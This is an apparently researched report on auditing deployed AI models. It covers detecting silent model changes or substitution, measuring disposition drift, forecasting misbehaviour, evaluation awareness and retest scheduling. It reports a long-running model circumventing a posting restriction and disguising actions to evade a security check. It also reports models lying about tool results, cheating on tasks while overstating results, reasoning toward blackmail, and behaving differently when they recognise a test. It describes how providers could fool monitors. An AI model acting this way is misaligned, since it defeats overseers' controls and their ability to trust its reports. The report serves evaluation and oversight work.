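The monitor gave very different results for companies that hosted the same model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra counted as a change, while the monitor found no changes at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. In December, it detected a change at another host, Parasail. Nobody had altered the model, but Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

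Leshin and colleagues do not give a price. If each request used 20 tokens of input and 5 of output, a fingerprint would cost about $0.10 at the prices that Chauvin and colleagues used for log-probability tracking. This table compares a year of monitoring, with a check every hour for the first two methods and every four hours for Stability Monitor:

| Monitor | Information it needs | Requests per year | Yearly cost |
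|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 8,760 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | First token of the answer | 131,400 | $2.20 |
| Stability Monitor | Short answers | 1,752,000 | About $210 |

The cheaper methods examine only the first token of a response, so they can miss a change that affects only later text, such as a tendency to stop sooner. The answers Stability Monitor uses are also only a few tokens long. None of the three methods can identify what has changed.

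### Providers who hide a change

All three monitors assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. A provider who wanted to hide a change could look for the tests, and an account that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot. The provider could then answer those requests with the old model and all others with the new one. It could also adjust the new model until it gave the old answers to the test prompts.

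Companies that resell access to other companies' models can profit by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheap one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own endpoint. They ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit used 250 requests spread over five such questions and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they analyzed. The test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute. But a different system prompt or sampling setting could also cause a failed audit, so failure does not prove fraud.

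A reseller can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. If a fraction q of requests goes to the substitute, the audit observes the mixture

P(observed) = (1 − q) × P(advertised) + q × P(substitute)

If a reseller sends a fraction q of requests to a substitute model, the overall difference from the advertised model is proportional to q, so the number of requests needed to detect the substitution grows roughly as 1/q². Detecting substitution in 10% of requests takes about 100 times as many requests as detecting it in all of them. If the reseller recognizes the audit questions and answers them all with the advertised model, sending more of them won't reveal the substitution.

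One defense is to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the API realistic user questions, once each. The auditor also collects many answers to each question from a trusted local copy of the model, and scores every answer by how unlikely its words are under that copy. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of scores. If the API's answers cluster at one end, the models probably differ. This test had more power than two older ones in trials that included hidden prompts and harmful training. Because it requires a trusted copy, outsiders can't use it on a model whose weights are secret.

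Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the test prompts into a public set that anyone can rerun and a private set that changes over time. If only the private prompts reveal a change, the provider may have adapted the model to the public ones. The tester would also have to vary accounts, locations and timing so that the provider doesn't recognize the tests. These measures make cheating harder, but they can't prove that the model is the same.

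### Cryptographic attestation

Attestation provides evidence about a model's configuration rather than its outputs. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify which software it has loaded. At startup, the provider commits to specific weights and settings. The hardware then certifies a signing key tied to that configuration, and the system signs every answer with the key. An auditor can check the signature without seeing the weights. If the provider changes anything covered by the commitment, the certificate changes too.

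Ristea and Mavroudis consider this the only one of the two approaches that can handle a provider who deliberately conceals changes. But the provider has to cooperate and set the system up honestly, and attestation gives no protection if the provider controls the whole certification process. Running large models this way would also require special hardware and a key management system that the AI industry does not yet have.

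Alternatively, the provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a busy service. A newer method is much faster but still needs the provider's cooperation.

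Attestation also can't show whether a change matters. A certificate that covered every detail of the serving system might change as often as OpenAI's identifiers do. One that covered only the weights would have stayed the same when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort. The auditor and the provider therefore need to know which changes affect behavior before they can decide what the certificate should cover.

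### Measuring whether dispositions have moved

A monitor's alarm could mean that the provider has replaced a server or that the model has become more willing to help with crimes. Safety evaluators care most about a model's dispositions, its stable behavioral tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. Kaplan's instrument measures changes in dispositions, with a stated minimum detectable change.

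Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether a model turns down resources or access beyond what its task needs. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six phrasings, for 180 prompts per topic. A third set has 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate AI model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned replies.

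In the null test described in the first section, each model version answered all the prompts twice. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then created drift of known strength by training copies of two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. Kaplan compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards. In one comparison, training on correct medical advice lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 31 percentage points.

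Replies to different phrasings of one question tend to be similar, so they are not independent evidence. Kaplan therefore calculated intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single replies. In some comparisons, the similarity tripled the variance, so 180 replies gave about as much information as 60 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored this would report intervals that were much too narrow.

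The smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer and about 11 points for a less consistent one. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would not help much, because the existing one accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability on self-interest.

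When the instrument detects no drift, it still gives a bound on how much drift there could be. For one copy, the measured drift was −1.2 points, and the 90% interval lay within 3 points of zero. This bound is more useful than a report of "no change" because a reader can decide whether a 3-point loss would be acceptable.

### Drift that reasoning hides

That copy had trained on data that were 75% harmful. It was a version of Qwen3.5-9B, the small reasoning model mentioned in the first section, and Kaplan had tested it with reasoning switched on. These are the changes in self-interest for several copies with reasoning on and off, in percentage points, along with those for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase:

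| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable drift until 90% of the training data was harmful. Measurements of the model's internal activity moved steadily as the harmful share grew, and so did its answers with reasoning off. This suggests that the model had learned the harmful tendency and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. The internal measurements alone would have been misleading, because training on correct advice moved one of them about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it.

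In a separate experiment with the 75% copy, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, which fell from 21 points to 5. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. In that test the drift was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter, although the evidence that filler helps at all is weak.

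The model does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions. Its written reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, and misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies. Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. Training on examples that include reasoning would help test the first explanation.

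This is strong evidence that a safety test's result can depend on the reasoning setting, at least in this model. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, because Kaplan used two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and created the drift deliberately instead of observing a provider's update. Kaplan also did only one training run for most of the harmful shares. The copies tested with reasoning on ran on different servers, which alone could shift the results by up to about 3 points. The questions looked like tests, so a model with evaluation awareness could have hidden drift on purpose, although the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others.

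Providers sometimes change reasoning settings, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. There is no evidence that this change affected Claude's safety, but a test at high reasoning effort would not have ruled out an effect. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off and reporting the difference.

The choice of questions matters as much as the settings. A test with no questions about sycophancy would probably have missed the problem with GPT-4o. An average score can also hide a large change in one disposition. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the copy trained entirely on harmful advice scored only 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points.

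Kaplan had the weights and could rerun every version. Someone who uses a hosted model has to collect baseline replies before the provider changes anything, because the old version may disappear. Storing the full replies is better than storing only the scores, because the user can later classify the old and new replies with the same AI judge. Any bias that affects both sets equally then cancels out. If the judge is also a hosted model, a difference between last year's scores and this year's could come from a change in the judge rather than in the model under test.

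## How well tests of one AI model predict its deployment and its successors

Even when testers know exactly which model produced a result, that result may not predict how the model will behave in deployment or how its successor will behave. People will use the model in ways the test did not cover, and the developer will replace it within months. Researchers have checked predictions about deployment by comparing forecasts made before a launch with what happened after it, and predictions about successors by rerunning old studies on new models.

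### Published findings rerun on newer models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, took 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs). They reran each one on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date. They then compared the end of that line with the original paper:

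relative effect = fitted effect on September 30, 2026 / effect in the original paper

The value is 1 for an effect that has kept its original size and 0 for one that has disappeared. A finding has expired if the value is 0.2 or less. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. That finding expires when the fitted share of fake citations falls to 11%. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation when Queen and Zou gave them the same prompts, though some other models still do.

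| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Social biases, invented names of software packages, susceptibility to jailbreaks |
| Persisted | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | AI judges favoring their own work, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

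Most of the 50 findings had expired or weakened within 15 months of publication. The expired ones are mostly failures of ability, which developers have strong reasons to fix. One finding reversed. Models used to prefer abstracts written by AI, but the trend line now points slightly the other way. The most useful result for a red team is about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer forbids. Models have become harder to jailbreak, though it is still possible, so an old attack success rate probably overstates the risk from a new model.

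Three of the ten findings about models as judges persisted or strengthened, compared with 11 of all 50. Groups of ten are too small to establish that research areas differ by this much.

Queen and Zou chose 50 widely cited findings, not a random sample, which further limits what the result shows. With a random sample, the 44% that expired would imply a true share between about 31% and 58% of all findings. Developers have heard about famous failures and may have trained them away, much as traders removed published price patterns, while obscure weaknesses survived. Luck may also have inflated some of the original effects, though Queen and Zou's reproduction checks should catch the worst cases. The verdicts also describe a trend across all 20 models, so a finding can expire while the effect stays strong in one of them. Anyone who depends on a single model should rerun the test on that model.

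Iacono points out that one new release can overturn a ranking of models by ability, while a finding about how far students trust AI may stay informative for much longer. Problems arise when a paper generalizes from one model to AI as a whole. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on Queen and Zou's study, gives the example of an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. All its AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Turner finds the exam study sound, and it remains good evidence about GPT-4o.

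### Running a new model on old conversations

A developer can avoid relying on old answers by giving old questions to the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
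2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have an AI grader label every reply for each known kind of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

In the notation of the first section, the forecast combines old cases with new responses:

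forecast rate = Σ P_old(x) × P_new(misbehavior | x), summed over every conversation x

The method therefore accounts for any change in how the model responds. It still makes wrong predictions if people start to use the new model differently.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, programs that use the API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI learn from their data. They tracked 20 categories, of which 11 cover harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and most of the rest cover deception or evasion, such as lying about what a tool returned.

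In the main trial, on GPT-5.4, the team compared its forecasts with two alternatives. The first, the previous-rate baseline, predicts that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the one before it. The second, Challenging Prompts, is a conventional safety test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the categories, and the team converted its results into forecasts using the relation between test scores and real rates for earlier models.

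The team registered a scoring rule in advance. If a forecast gives probability p to a behavior, and the graders then find it in K of N replies, the score is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, because it means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising.

### How the forecasts did

The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team found and corrected two errors in the baselines after seeing the outcomes.

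| Forecasts | Categories won against previous rates | p-value | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

A p-value of 0.66 means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would favor the simulation by at least this much about two-thirds of the time. So the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It probably beat the conventional test, but Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes and do not treat that result as confirmed.

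The simulation won most categories and still did slightly worse on the average score, because common behaviors dominate that score. Three of them account for nearly all of the gap. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what the model's reasoning treats as false | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
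| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation's loss on made-up facts and its gain on lying about tools almost cancel out. Most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking.

Some of the more favorable results also need to be compared with a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviors are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this ordering right will have a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the simulation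 across releases. For GPT-5.4, reusing the previous model's rates gave about the same median error.

### When the previous model's rates are good enough

The two methods succeed in different places. Where the true rate changed by less than 1.5-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in only three of nine categories. Where it changed by more, the simulation won 8 of 11. (A coin would win at least 8 of 11 about 11% of the time, so even this advantage is uncertain.)

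Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the previous-rate baseline assumes no change, so its error equals the change in the rate. If a rate goes from 10 to 12, the old figure is wrong by a factor of 1.2, and a simulation that is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 will usually do worse. An old record is therefore good enough when the likely change is smaller than the error of the new measurement. The same trade-off applies when choosing how many months of results to average.

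Nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and trusting the simulation whenever it predicted a large change would not have worked here. For eight behaviors, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from the previous model's rate by at least 1.5-fold. The forecast was closer to the actual rate for four of them, and the previous model's rate was closer for the other four.

Comparing a simulated rate with another simulated rate works better than comparing it with an actual one. The forecast for harassment was 36.5 per 100,000, which looks like a large fall from GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0. But the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 had been 37.6, so the simulations implied almost no change. An error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. Williams and colleagues used this comparison to predict whether each kind of harmful content would become more or less common. Where the actual rate changed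 by at least 1.5-fold, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases across three releases, against 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, they were right in 20, against 16 for Challenging Prompts. The method is thus a fair guide to which behaviors are getting worse, but less reliable for exact rates.

### The missed forecast for calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only new kind of misalignment Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases. When they later simulated the GPT-5.1 launch, their automated search found calculator hacking, so the method could have detected it before release. But for GPT-5.4, the forecast rate was 21 times too low, while the old rate was only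 about three times too low.

To find the cause of such errors, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Write R for the actual rate, S_new for the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations and S_old for the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's. Then

S_old / R = (S_new / R) × (S_old / S_new)

The factor S_new / R measures how far the simulation differs from the real service, and S_old / S_new measures the effect of using older conversations. Suppose the actual rate is 20 and the simulated rates are 10 on new conversations and 12 on old ones. The simulation halves the rate and the old conversations raise it by a fifth, so the forecast of 12 is too low by a factor of about 1.7.

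Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. The calculator hacking error is therefore a measurement fault and doesn't show that old conversations are a poor guide. Even so, an occasional 21-fold error makes every surprising forecast harder to believe.

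### How quickly the questions go out of date

A model's misbehavior rate also changes during deployment. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more within one deployment than between successive models. But in the categories that varied most, changing the model made the larger difference. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during these deployments, so the data can't be used to determine how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, the latest weeks may be a better starting point for a forecast than the previous model's average rate.

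Much older conversations were still useful for forecasting. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

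This is encouraging for outside auditors, who can't see a developer's private logs. They usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and some forms of deception are hard to spot without it. When the graders saw only the replies, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though chance could explain the difference. Together with Queen and Zou's findings, the result suggests that old questions stay useful longer than old answers. But WildChat contains only chats, and conversations from 2023 are a poor guide to how people now use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools.

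Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge model comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the sessions apart. When they ran GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, its misbehavior rates roughly matched the real ones. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not report whether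 those were accurate.

### Failures that no existing test covered

Old conversations can reveal only the behaviors that their messages provoke. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a prediction that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. It found no new kind in about 700,000 conversations, where a behavior that common should have appeared about 20 times. This conclusion assumes that the automated search detects any behavior that appears at least ten times, and the only evidence for this is that the search found calculator hacking.

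Larger surprises can come from a model with new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company gave some employees access and monitored the model. Earlier models had usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case, its instructions said to post results only internally, but it spent an hour getting past the barrier that should have stopped it and published them outside the company. In another, it disguised its actions so that an automatic security check would not stop it.

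OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures. Short tests can miss such failures even when a model's tendency at each step stays the same. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each step of trying to get around a restriction. It will try at least once in about 2% of 20-step tests, but in about 86% of 2,000-step tasks. In OpenAI's case the tendency had changed as well, because the older models gave up. The earlier safety results could have been accurate and still contained no information about hour-long attempts, just as KataGo's record contained none about the cyclic attack.

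OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step could look acceptable by itself. When it then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. After restoring limited access, the company saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

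As with the patched Go programs, the replay is better evidence about known failures than about new ones. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, and that developers need limited releases, monitoring and a way to roll back a model.

### How easily models can recognize a test

Even a test that covers the right behavior may measure it badly if the model can tell that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize this, whether or not it then behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to read each transcript and classify it as a test or as real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test. They also searched for what they call metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how overseers will judge the model. (This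 has nothing to do with the metagame in competitive games.)

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

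The detector labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues, such as questions in exam format. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures show that a model can recognize tests when asked, but not that it usually considers whether it is being tested. The 26.8% for scheming tests comes largely from one of the 15 datasets, which gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned a safety test in 44% of those runs. It never did so in eight of the other datasets, although nearly all of those eight were just as easy for the detector to recognize. A model could also notice a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

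OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three ways the company measures alignment and where each falls short. The three are fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that actively search for misbehavior. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports the company's view that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal that a scenario is a test.

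### Whether recognition changes behavior

The clearest early evidence came from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals nobody gave them. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert behavior fell from around 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the researchers showed that recognizing a test made the models scheme less, so part of the improvement may appear only in tests.

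Anthropic found a similar effect by intervening inside one of its Claude models, according to the company's safety report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. When researchers suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, misaligned behavior rose moderately. Suppressing random signals, or other signals related to testing, had much smaller effects.

Other studies find little effect, as the robot test *SayDo* did, or the opposite effect, which *EvalDetectBench* warned about. For example, Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes Google DeepMind's finding that its Gemini model did not reliably behave better when it recognized that a scenario was artificial. Gemini acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was plainly the intended solution.

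*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) may explain why the results differ. The paper compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

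So a model's guess about what the evaluators want seems to affect its behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. A model that believes a test measures safety will tend to act safely, but if it believes the same test measures persistence, it may ignore a restriction that it would respect in real work. This would explain both the improvement in the scheming tests and the blackmail in Google's scenario, although neither study tested the explanation in this way.

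### When an old test stops working

A simple formula shows what would make a test lose its validity as models improve. Let q be the share of test runs in which a model recognizes the test, u its misbehavior rate when it does not, and r its rate when it does. Then

measured rate = (1 − q) × u + q × r

If models rarely mistake real use for a test, the rate in ordinary use is about u, and the test is off by q × (r − u). In the hypothetical models below, u is always 10%:

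| Model | q | r | Measured rate | Rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 2% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Successor that spots more tests | 90% | 2% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Successor that spots tests but does not react | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Successor that takes tests for a game | 90% | 30% | 28% | 10% |

An evaluator who compared the old model with the first successor would report that misbehavior had fallen by two-thirds, although users would see no improvement. A constant bias would do less harm, because the test would still rank the models correctly. A test stops being a fair comparison when q or r changes between models.

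Current models can already identify nearly all conventional tests when asked, so the larger danger may be a change in how they react to being tested. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that this has happened. The experiment used a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, the cheating rate fell from 57% to 53% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for its successor, Fable 5.2.

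Only four days earlier, peralice had reported that models often keep cheating even when a test is obvious. That was a reasonable summary of the models then available, but the next release was an exception. Evidence that recognizing a test has little effect on behavior comes from particular models, so it can go out of date like any other behavioral record.

Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated on most tasks in a benchmark that peralice was helping to build. Its cheating rate averaged about 10%, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws, and it seemed to overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. Its low cheating rate may therefore reflect skill at recognizing deliberate temptations more than honesty. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

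Malware analysts have long dealt with a similar problem. They run a suspicious program in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox, such as virtual hardware, a lack of personal files or a mouse that never moves, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. Analysts respond by making the sandbox look more like a computer in daily use, and by running the same program in two different environments. A difference in behavior is a reason for suspicion, even if the program did nothing harmful in either environment.

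Deployment simulation likewise tries to make tests of AI models realistic. It has to be updated constantly, because a cue too subtle for one model may be obvious to the next. Malware authors deliberately add checks for test environments, always to make their programs look harmless, whereas a model's reaction to a test can make it look either better or worse than it is. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will misbehave at least as much in deployment as it did in a test, and they have to measure the reaction for each new model.

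An evaluator can start with little effort by running each old test in two versions, with and without a line stating that it is a test. About 35 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a reaction as strong as Fable 5.2's. Detecting the four-point difference measured for Fable 5.1 with the same probability would take about 2,400 runs of each. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study reacted to the purpose of a test but not to the bare statement that it was a test, so the evaluator should add a third version that states the real purpose and a fourth that states a false purpose.

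## Deciding when to test again and what to assume until then

Testing again costs money, but so does relying on a record that has gone out of date. If p is the probability that the record is stale, L the loss from relying on it if it is, and C the cost of a new test, a retest pays for itself when

p × L > C

Suppose a company is about to launch a product on the strength of an old safety test. A new test would cost $20,000, and launching on a stale result would cost $200,000. The company should retest if the record has more than a 10% chance of being stale. If relevant changes come at random, 0.6 times a year on average, the chance of at least one within t years is

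p = 1 − e^(−0.6t)

This reaches 10% after about nine weeks. With a loss of $1 million, the limit would be 2%, and the wait would be less than two weeks. If the loss were under $20,000, the test would never be worth paying for.

The 0.6 figure is an assumption. It is lower than the 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year detected through log-probability tracking, because some changes behind a model name don't affect the behavior in question.

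The nine weeks apply to a single decision. If the company relies on the record every day, and a stale one costs it $200,000 a year for as long as it stays in use, nine weeks is too soon to test again. Testing less often saves money on tests but leaves a stale record in use for longer. If C is the cost of a test, λ the number of changes a year and ℓ the yearly loss from a stale record, the cheapest interval is roughly √(2C/(λℓ)), which is 30 weeks here (an exact calculation gives 34). A test that costs four times as much should therefore run about half as often.

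### Events, monitors and imperfect tests

A known event can suddenly raise the probability of staleness. Suppose the provider announces a new model version three weeks after the last test, when p is only about 3%. The company estimates a 30% chance that the new version changed the tested behavior. Then p rises to 1 − 0.97 × 0.70, or about 32%, and the expected loss is about $65,000. The company should retest at once.

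A less alarming event makes the retest due sooner, but not immediately. If reports of a new attack campaign have a 5% chance of making the record stale, the retest is due less than five weeks after the last test instead of nine. With these figures, any event with at least a 10% chance of making the record stale justifies an immediate test.

If a monitor raises no alert, the company can wait longer before testing again. With a monitor that catches 80% of relevant changes as they happen, only 0.12 a year go unnoticed, and the company can wait about 46 weeks. The company would first need evidence that the monitor catches that many, because one that compares a model's first tokens may miss a change in how the model handles dangerous requests.

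The rule so far assumes a perfect test. If a test detects a stale record with probability s, and raises a false alarm with probability f at a cost of F, it is worth running when

p × s × L − (1 − p) × f × F > C

Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts and concludes that the attack success rate has risen from 3% if seven or more succeed. This test would detect a rise to 8% about 70% of the time and give a false alarm about 3% of the time if the rate hasn't changed. If a false alarm costs $50,000, the test becomes worthwhile when p reaches about 15%, which takes 14 weeks instead of nine. A weaker test is worth less, so the company should buy it later or pay for a better one.

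A clean result from this test would lower p from 15% to about 5%, so the next test would be due after about ten weeks. This assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the change. If the test missed it because the model recognized the test, or because no attempt tested the affected behavior, repeating the same test won't help.

### Calendars and triggers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed, among other things, how often to update risk models, which estimate how an AI system could lead to serious harm and take some of their inputs from safety tests. The participants did not agree on a frequency, but they generally agreed that changes in the evidence should trigger updates and that a fixed calendar alone is not enough. Scheduled updates can come too late when much is changing and waste effort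 when nothing is. Plausible triggers they identified include the release of a much more capable model, a documented new attack campaign, a new capability test and the failure of a core assumption.

The last trigger works only if somebody has written the assumptions down. Participants favored a log that lists the assumption behind each figure, the evidence for it and how confident the modelers are in it. A red team's log might include "attackers make about 1,000 attempts a month" or "the output filter is running". When an incident report or usage data contradict an entry, the team can see which estimates depend on it.

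Triggers prompt a retest only when somebody notices an event. The random changes in the retest rule's formula are the ones nobody notices, and only scheduled retests protect against them. An outside evaluator who hears about few changes therefore needs a shorter interval between scheduled retests than the developer does.

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared the two approaches on 1.35 million loans, using a program that predicts which borrowers will default. They trained the program on loans from before 2010 and then ran it on each year's loans through 2018. Retraining cost 5 units, and recalibrating, which adjusts the program's stated probabilities but not its ranking of borrowers, cost 1.

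| Policy | Average AUC | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.032 | 0 |
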